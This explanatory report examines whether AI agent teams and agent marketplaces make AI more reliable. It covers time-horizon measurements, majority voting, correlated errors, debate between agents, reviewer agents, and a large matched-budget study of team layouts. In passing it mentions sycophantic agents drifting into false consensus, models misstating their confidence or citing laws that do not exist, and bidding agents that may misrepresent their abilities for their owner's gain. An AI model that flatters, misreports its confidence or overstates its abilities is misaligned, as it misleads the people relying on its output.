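# Do more AI agents make AI more reliable? Agent teams, agent marketplaces and their risks for organisations

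## What are the limits of a single AI agent, and what are agent teams and marketplaces supposed to fix?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, plans a step, uses software tools to carry it out (for example, to search the web or edit a file), observes the result and plans again, until it finishes or reaches a limit that its operator set. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. A single agent can now complete some jobs that would take a skilled person about three working days, but the same agent can fail at a much shorter job without warning.

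Suppliers and researchers propose two remedies for the limits of a single agent. An organisation can run several agents as a team, so that they divide the work or check one another. It can also get agents and their services through a marketplace, in the hope that choice and competition favour the reliable ones. Whether either remedy works depends on what goes wrong when one agent works alone.

### The parts of an agent

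*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, defines an agent by the loop it runs in, so a model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent. Software around the model, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The harness can also stop the loop at checkpoints until a person approves the next action. Other software, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools, stored notes and outside services.

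The model's only information about the job is the text in its input, and the context window is the most text it can take in at once. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formally describe how this input builds up. The agent's history begins with the task description. The model reads the history and picks an action, the environment returns a result, and the harness appends both to the history before the model reads it again. The input therefore grows with every step, and on a long job it can exceed the context window, so the harness has to drop or summarise part of it.

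In the definition that Kim and colleagues adopt, a single-agent system has one such loop that does all the perceiving, planning and acting, however many tools it uses. An agent that rereads and criticises its own draft is still a single-agent system, because the criticism happens inside the same loop.

Reid and colleagues also distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. An agent that reconciles a month of accounts correctly on one attempt in three is capable of the work, but not reliable enough to do it unsupervised.

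### How far one agent gets

The best-known measure of single agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t:

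P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here a and b are fitted separately for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses one half, where a = b log t. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

In March 2025 the best 50% horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

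This measures task difficulty, but people often misread it as how long an agent can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person would. The human times are also based on people new to the job, like freelancers or recent hires, so a colleague who knows the project might finish a 27-hour task in much less time.

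The exact horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's chart to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for an AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

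Results from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, and it ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

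OpenAI and METR measured different things, so the exact difference between their figures isn't meaningful. But the gap is in the direction one would expect from METR's own findings. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when the scoring is holistic. Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

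### Why half the time is not enough

If a firm hands a hundred jobs to an agent overnight and half come back wrong, someone has to find out which half. This can take little work for software, because automatic tests catch many of the failures. Reid and colleagues regard software as something of an exception for this reason. In law, a qualified practitioner has to read the results, and the cost of that reading may cancel most of the agent's savings. The agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which results need reading, because language models frequently misstate it.

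Running the agent again helps less than one might expect. METR looked at an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. On the rest, the outcome varied from run to run. If the agent succeeds half the time on those variable tasks, three attempts would give at least one success on about 62% of all the tasks. If it had an even chance on every task, the figure would be 87.5%. The firm also still has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

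A business that wants to leave an agent unattended will often want it to succeed about 99% of the time, but METR publishes no time horizon at that level. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but this forecast is about the rate of improvement and doesn't show how long a task an agent can do today with 99% reliability.

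Firms already seem to be working within these limits. In consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms mainly used agents for internal work whose output a person or a program can check, and for customer-facing work so tightly scoped that the agent has few choices to make.

### What goes wrong when an agent works alone

An agent's errors accumulate over a long job. If a job takes n steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then its chance of completing the job without error is p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37, so the agent fails nearly two-thirds of such jobs. Its chance of having made no errors falls below 50% at the 69th step. To finish 99% of 100-step jobs, it would need to be right about 99.99% of the time at each step.

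Real agents can do better or worse than this formula predicts. They see the results of their actions, and an error message or a failed test often lets them fix a mistake. If an agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing a hundred steps without an uncorrected error rises to about 90%. But errors are seldom independent. Reid and colleagues observe that in long-range planning, early errors compound over every later step, and there is no ground truth to check the plan against. Much of the case for agent teams depends on the share of mistakes that somebody catches in time.

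Long jobs also produce long histories, which models use imperfectly. Reid and colleagues list losing track of the task over longer contexts as a characteristic failing of language models. A larger context window delays when the harness must discard something, but a model can still miss an instruction well inside the window. Dividing a job among several agents gives each one less to read. But as Kim and colleagues describe, a lone agent has access to everything that has happened so far, while a team has to compress its information into messages and loses some of it in the process.

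A single agent also lacks an independent check. It can review its own work, but it does so with the same model and the same history. If it misread a contract clause at step 3, the misreading is still in the text it consults at step 60. A second agent that starts from the original contract does not inherit that mistake, but it may well make the same one if it runs on the same model. Such correlated errors limit what voting and checking among agents can achieve.

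The last limit is speed, which is the least serious one when the alternative is a person. A single agent takes its steps in order, which matters mainly when a job splits into independent parts. For example, many agents working at once would search ten million words for one passage faster than a single agent. METR deliberately leaves such work out of its measure and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The 27 hours therefore refer to the kind of work that is hardest to divide among agents.

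### Four ways to arrange a team

A multi-agent system, or agent team, consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share records while they work. Kim and colleagues distinguish four layouts. For example, a firm might want to know which of its 400 supplier contracts allow a price rise next year.

In the independent layout, several agents work separately and a program merges their results. Each agent might read a quarter of the contracts, or every agent might read all of them and the program might keep the majority answer. The centralised layout adds an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator, which can reject a bad answer before it enters the final report. A decentralised team has no orchestrator, and the agents message one another as peers, so an agent that cannot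 interpret an unusual clause can ask whether the others have seen it. The hybrid layout keeps the orchestrator and also lets the workers message one another.

All four layouts have handoffs, which a single agent does not: points where work or information passes from one agent to another or into the merged result. Handoffs give a team more chances to catch mistakes but also new places to make them. Which effect is larger depends on the layout and the task.

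Most organisations had not got this far by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found that firms ran several agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding, where commercial products already start worker agents under an orchestrator. Some customer-service systems also route a query to a specialist agent, usually along with the whole conversation, but often only one agent is active at a time.

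### Two kinds of marketplace

The word "marketplace" covers two different things. One is an agent catalogue, where organisations find, buy or install agents that others have made, much as they would buy software. People choose the agent, which then works inside the buyer's business. This appeals to firms without technical staff because they can obtain a specialist agent, but they take on the risk of depending on a supplier whose product they may be unable to inspect.

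In an agent-to-agent market, agents search, bargain and buy on behalf of their principals, the people or organisations they act for. For example, a purchasing agent might ask five hauliers' agents for prices and accept one offer without a person reading any of them. A catalogue could improve reliability by helping a buyer pick a better agent, whereas an agent-to-agent market would have to do so by matching each task, as it arises, with the agent best placed to do it.

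That second idea is more than forty years old. In 1980 the computer scientist R. G. Smith published the contract net protocol, a set of rules for sharing out work among computers on a network. A machine that needs a task done acts as manager and broadcasts an announcement with a description of the task, the eligibility requirements, what a bid must contain and a deadline. Machines with spare capacity compare the announcements they receive and bid for the task that suits them best. The manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder, which can split the task and become a manager itself. Smith illustrated the scheme with a network of sensors that tracks vehicles.

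Modern orchestrators and agent-to-agent markets both resemble this design, but bids in a market are harder to trust. Smith's machines belonged to one system and served one purpose, so the manager had no reason to doubt a bid's description of what a machine could do. In a market, the bidder may be an agent working for another company, which profits from winning the contract whether or not its agent is the best one for the job.

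### The sellers' claim

Companies that sell agent software present teams as a cure for most of these limits. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, for example, says single agents are prone to losing context and more likely to leave fabricated answers uncorrected. It promises that teams will be highly accurate because "built-in review loops and consensus improve results". In its account, one agent creates the work, a second reviews it, and the system corrects itself before the user sees anything. Salesforce concedes that dialogue between agents uses more tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers measure computation), but expects better accuracy and wider automation to repay the cost.

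Salesforce supports none of this with measurements. What it describes as a single agent is mostly a single prompt, with a person retrying by hand when the answer is poor, whereas an agent in the sense used by Reid and colleagues already retries, runs tests and adapts to what it observes. The narrower claim to test is therefore that a team with review loops or consensus succeeds more consistently than one capable agent with the same tools and the same limit on computation.

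## Does having several agents vote on or check the same work make it reliable?

The case for asking several agents the same question rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. In it, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each member is right with probability p and that the votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Adding members makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above one half, with its chance of being right approaching 100% as the group grows, but less likely to be right if p is below one half, in which case the best group has one member.

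A majority of three is right when all three voters are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The majority vote of three agents that are each right 80% of the time is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such agents the figure is 94%, and with nine it is 98%. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

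Agents usually have more than two possible answers, which helps a vote because agents that make different mistakes do not form a majority. If three agents give three different answers, the user can also tell that a person should look at the question.

### Voting at every step

Voting looks even better on long jobs. The earlier agent, which makes an error at 1% of steps, has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step job without an error. If three agents carry out each step and the next step starts from the majority's result, the majority is wrong only when at least two agents are, which happens at about 0.03% of steps. The chance of a flawless job rises to about 97%.

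The agents have to vote at every step. If three agents each did the whole job alone and then voted on the finished results, at least two of them would have a flawless result only about 30% of the time, compared with 37% for one agent. Voting only at the end makes the outcome worse because each agent's chance of finishing a long job without an error is below Condorcet's threshold of 50%.

The 97% also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Suppose half of the errors are common to all three agents, so at 0.5% of steps they all make the same mistake and the vote confirms it. The chance of completing 100 steps without a shared mistake is 0.995^100, or about 61%, and the remaining errors lower the chance of an error-free result to about 60%. Even a thousand agents would stay below 61%. If only one error in ten is common to all three, the figure is about 88%. How much voting helps therefore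 depends mostly on how often the agents make the same mistake.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions all run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a variant with two programs to control its flaps and slats. If the two outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

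Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

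Each program succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and some came from ordinary gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case.

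Knight and Leveson concluded that the technique may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated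 the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 of the million inputs for single programs to 131 for majorities of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting one program, which better testing could have removed. The worst teams of three still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which programs in each language had failed together.

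### How often language models make the same mistake

A common way to try to make agents' errors independent is to mix models from different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An organisation that upgrades every agent in a team to a more accurate model will therefore see fewer mistakes, but the agents may be more likely to share the mistakes that remain.

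*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even higher agreement in a test of 15 models. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these failures came mostly from missing information rather than shared misconceptions. A few questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and others depended on court rulings issued after their training. A team of agents that all received the same incomplete instructions would fail in the same way.

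A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, much better than the individual models' average of about 75%. But the best model scored 90.5% alone, so combining its answers with those of weaker models lowered accuracy. A vote is useful to an organisation that doesn't know which model is best for its work, but testing the models on that work may be more useful.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify a correct answer that only one model gives. In theory, software called a router could learn to choose the right model for each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four routers on a different but partly overlapping pool of 15 models. Each achieved less than a tenth of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

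Chen also identifies a limit on any method that picks one of the members' answers, including a vote. If all the models are wrong together on a fraction β of the questions, no such method can be right more often than 1 − β. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger pool failed on the same problem 5.2% of the time. That estimate comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. But the estimate is more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, so checking models in pairs can make a large team look safer than it is.

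### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine voters count as nine independent votes if φ = 0 and as one if φ = 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

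Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the number of effective votes was almost the same in a separate task, where the models picked the better of two responses.

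The correlation can be much higher. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies made predictions about shares, and their errors were so alike (φ = 0.96) that the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. A majority vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 65% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 60% of the time, about the same as one model.

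Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They compared the reliability gained by voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Voting achieved 27% of the expected gain with three programs from the same model and 44% with programs from different models. Varying the instructions made little difference, even when one version asked for unconventional solutions. This suggests that running a single model under several job titles may not help much either. No combination beat the best model. The strongest pair reached 97% reliability, while the better model in that pair reached 98% alone.

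Choosing models because they behave differently brings another modest gain. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On a test covering many academic subjects, for instance, the diverse groups gave 9.0 wrong majority answers per hundred questions, against 9.9 for the other groups. The largest reduction, 4.3 per hundred, was on a very hard exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered. That may be worthwhile if a person can deal with the unanswered questions.

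### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for voting comes from a task where the agents' errors were close to independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

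MAKER gave each agent a single move to make. The agent received the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so it didn't have to read a long history. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent.

Several agents made each move independently, and the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and faces a single rival, it wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

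p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that got about one move in a thousand wrong when its responses were short. An agent with that error rate has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. By this formula, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%.

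Before counting the votes, the system also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format and requested a new one. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model had gone wrong early on and kept going. Few responses were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where the first two votes on a move were both wrong. Those cases had been more common than chance would predict.

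MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. The system settled most moves in the first three rounds of voting, though one needed 18.

Voting worked here even though all the votes came from the same model, because the agents already had the right strategy and their mistakes were mostly random slips. A slip on one attempt is unlikely to recur on the next. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs of the model never went wrong on the same one. This is consistent with the evidence on correlated errors, because the geometry mistakes in the missile programs were misconceptions, which tend to recur when the question is asked again.

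Few business tasks have the features that made this possible. Someone has to know in advance how to divide the work into small steps, and at each step the agents must be more likely to give the correct answer than any other. The current state of the task has to contain everything the next agent needs, which is easy with disks on pegs but hard in a negotiation. The system must also recognise when two answers are the same. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each agent, because agents that make many decisions seldom produce matching answers.

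The firm with 400 supplier contracts could ask several agents whether each contract allows a price rise and count the votes. It could not count votes on a plan for renegotiating the contracts, because no two agents would write the same plan. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be split into steps that agents can vote on, though they had encouraging early results with agents that divide up long multiplications themselves. The Towers of Hanoi experiment is evidence about voting rather than a practical use of it, because an ordinary program can solve the puzzle faster and more cheaply.

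### When agents discuss their answers

In multi-agent debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and then answers again, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. Debate is meant to let an agent with a good argument persuade the rest, but it also means that the agents' answers are no longer independent. Language models tend to agree with views in their input. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) points out that this tendency, called sycophancy, can lead a group to a false consensus.

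*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. In its model, each agent starts with a degree of belief in every possible answer, counts the answers the others gave and shifts its beliefs towards the common ones. The agents' average accuracy is then a martingale, meaning its expected value in the next round equals its present value. Some debates improve accuracy and others reduce it, but on average the rounds add nothing, and any gain comes from the vote. The model's weakness is that its agents see only each other's answers, while a real argument can contain a fact or a calculation that changes the result.

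A fair test therefore compares a debate with a vote among repeated answers from the same model. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debated for three rounds and beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics and by 5.7 and 6.6 points on two sets of general questions. They had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model, which scored 2.3 points higher on one set. The debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because every agent reread the growing transcript.

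In the transcripts, agents changed from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Teams of different models overturned 64% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. But independent voting was at least as accurate as debate and used less computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

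The effect of discussion also depends on how many agents are wrong at the start. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with repeated sampling when some of three agents held false information. On questions of moral judgment, with one misinformed agent, debate was right 81% of the time and sampling 88%. With two misinformed agents, debate was right 56% of the time and sampling 35%. This is probably because a vote overrules a lone dissenter, whereas in a debate the dissenter can persuade the others, whether it is right or wrong. On a set of factual questions, neither method was clearly better.

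### A second opinion and an external check

A reviewer agent that reads the same material as the author agent gives a second opinion, which helps less the more errors the two share. Suppose the author agent answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. An equally accurate reviewer answers the same questions and approves the answers that match its own. If their errors are independent, the reviewer approves about 68 answers, of which 94% are right. If half of each agent's errors are shared and the rest are independent, it approves about 82, of which 86% are right. If they make all the same errors, it approves all 100, of which 80% are right, the same as without a review.

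Such a reviewer also can't settle the disagreements it finds. In this example, half of the answers it rejects are correct, so someone else has to decide. Kim, Garg and colleagues found both problems when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, and it marked down models that were more accurate than it was. It especially overrated weaker models from its own company.

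A reviewing agent is most useful for catching slips, such as a dropped minus sign or a skipped clause, because it starts without the author's history and is unlikely to make the same mistake. This assumes that it judges the work on its merits rather than deferring to a higher-ranking agent.

An external check brings in evidence that the agents did not produce. A test suite runs a program on inputs with known correct outputs, and a proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical argument. In the Colombian study, the models answered from memory, and only about half of the laws they cited in their written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong law or did not exist. A second model working from memory could easily approve an invented article of law, but a reviewer that opens the official text can check whether the article exists. Such a reviewer can add a great deal even if it runs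 on the same model as the agent that wrote the answer, because it has information that agent lacked.

External checks also miss errors. All 48 programs in the 2026 missile experiment had passed their 200 tests, but 21 of them later failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch most random faults and leave those that come from difficult parts of the problem or from typical misconceptions, which could explain why several programs so often share the faults that survive testing. If so, testing and voting partly catch the same errors, and adding a vote after good tests helps less than either method's record would suggest.

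The tests must also come from a different source than the work. If an agent misreads a specification and then writes its own tests, work based on the misreading will pass them. Nogueira and colleagues let agents generate the test inputs for their 224 problems but took the correct outputs from programs that people had written.

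## With the same computing budget, when does a team beat one agent?

Three agents that vote on an answer use about three times as much computation as one. A fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget, which it can use to reason longer, search more or review its draft. Many reports of successful teams lack this comparison. In one of the largest projects at a frontier laboratory, for example, the researchers never tried a single agent, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026).

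Kim and colleagues ran the most comprehensive experiment with matched budgets, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four team layouts (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid), usually with three worker agents. One model was no longer available for two task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, layout and task set. All of them used the same prompts and tools and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

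### One agent against four layouts

The table shows the average success rate of a single agent on each set of tasks, with the best and worst team layouts. Percentages with a plus or minus sign show the change relative to the single agent, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team layout | Worst team layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised, +80.8%) | independent, +57% |
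| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised, +9.2%) | independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised, +5.6%) | independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent, +1.7%) | centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid, −2.1%) | independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid, −39.1%) | independent, −70.0% |

Across all the layouts and task sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied greatly. Most of the gains came from financial analysis. On the other task sets, no layout beat a single agent by more than 9.2%.

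The independent layout did worst on five of the six sets. The program that merged the agents' answers only joined them together, without comparing them or taking a majority, so this result is not evidence against voting.

Kim and colleagues looked at records of the agents' work to see why the results for finance and planning differed so much. One Minecraft task was to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. A single agent needed three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team spent much of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

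The financial example was a question about a merger. The single agent got superficial results from a news search, searched the company's official filings in little depth, and then spent turns three to seven going through sources one at a time without covering enough of them. In the centralised team, one agent read regulatory news, another read the filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, all without having to wait for one another. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

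This suggests that a team does better than one agent when the parts of a task don't depend on one another, and worse when each step needs the result of the previous one. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the results, because financial analysis and Minecraft planning score almost the same on Kim and colleagues' complexity scale (0.41 and 0.42). However, the scores are based partly on how teams had performed, so they aren't independent evidence.

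The budgets may also have been less equal than they look. Kim and colleagues write that they gave single agents extra rounds to make up for the lack of parallel work, but the settings they list allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 in total. An agent that fails to cover enough sources in seven turns might do better with thirty, so some of the gain in finance could come from extra steps rather than from the division of labour.

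### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead as the extra turns a team takes, relative to a single agent:

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and independent teams took 11.4, or 58% more. Decentralised teams took 263% more turns than a single agent, centralised teams took 285% more, and hybrid teams took 515% more, at 44.3 turns.

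With a fixed budget, more turns leave less computation for each. If the budget is 4,800 tokens, a single agent that takes 7.2 turns can use about 670 tokens per turn. A hybrid team has about 110 per turn and uses some of them for messages. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which leaves about 30 tokens per turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two. The curve is a rough guide at best because it is based on averages from small teams. When they tested up to nine agents with two of the models, the weaker model did best with seven, and the stronger one stopped improving with fewer.

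Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. But their overall success rates, from 45.2% to 47.7% depending on the layout, were close to the single agents' 46.6%, so the benefits of checking seem to have roughly offset the drawbacks of coordination.

The teams did worse when measured by cost. A centralised team had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as a single agent, even though the two succeeded about equally often. If both used the same number of reasoning tokens, the difference must come from tokens outside that budget. The most likely source is text that several agents each have to read.

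### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that adding agents tends not to help if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The intuition is that a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, and every handoff risks turning a success into a failure.

The number comes from a statistical model that predicts success from 19 factors. Kim and colleagues derived the threshold from two of the terms that involve the number of agents, n:

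0.040 × log(1 + n) − 0.236 × P × log(1 + n)

P is the single agent's success rate, rescaled, like all the model's factors, to a common scale. Based on these two terms alone, more agents help while 0.236 × P is less than 0.040. The gain disappears at P = 0.17 on that scale, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

Two models' results on the software repairs illustrate the rule. GPT-5-nano, a small model, fixed 5% of the problems alone and between 25% and 35% in teams. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 70% alone and between 45% and 60% in teams. For 15 of the 16 pairs of model and task set from the software repairs and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent.

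That record is weaker than it sounds, because each result comes from only 20 tasks. If the measured success rate is 50%, the true rate could easily be 30% or 70%. Kim and colleagues also compared the single agent with the best of four team layouts, and the best of four noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. This comparison favours teams, so the evidence that they fail to help strong agents is better than the evidence that they help weak ones.

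The averages for whole task sets fit the rule less well. A single agent completed 63% of the office tasks, far above the threshold, but a decentralised team still did slightly better. Single agents completed about 35% of both the financial analysis and the command-line tasks, yet the best team gained 81% on financial analysis and 2% on command-line tasks. Whether a task divides naturally seems to matter more than how often one agent succeeds at it.

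The statistics are also fragile. Results from the same task set resemble one another, so 260 results from six sets provide much less evidence than 260 independent ones. After a correction for this, the term that produces the threshold is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate still significantly predicts how well all the systems do, but this may only mean that some tasks are easier for every system. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle in the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*).

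The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, based only on the AI model's capability, the number of tools in the task and the number of agents, explains 36%. The full model correctly predicted the best layout in 87% of the held-out cases from the original experiment. But when Kim and colleagues tested it on web research with three newer AI models, it predicted that the hybrid layout would do best for all three, and in all three cases another layout did best.

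Those three models did follow the broader pattern. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the web research tasks alone and gained only 6.7% from the best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved about 35% alone and gained around 40%.

### What "17.2 times" measures

In the study, independent teams failed on 63% of the tasks and single agents on 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio between 1.1 and 1.3. People often quote the study as showing that independent teams multiply errors by 17.2, but this cannot mean that they fail 17 times as often.

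The larger number is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. It is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Even read correctly, it is hard to interpret, because the same study records no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents never communicate. A January 2026 blog post by Kim and colleagues probably encouraged the misreading by describing the figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

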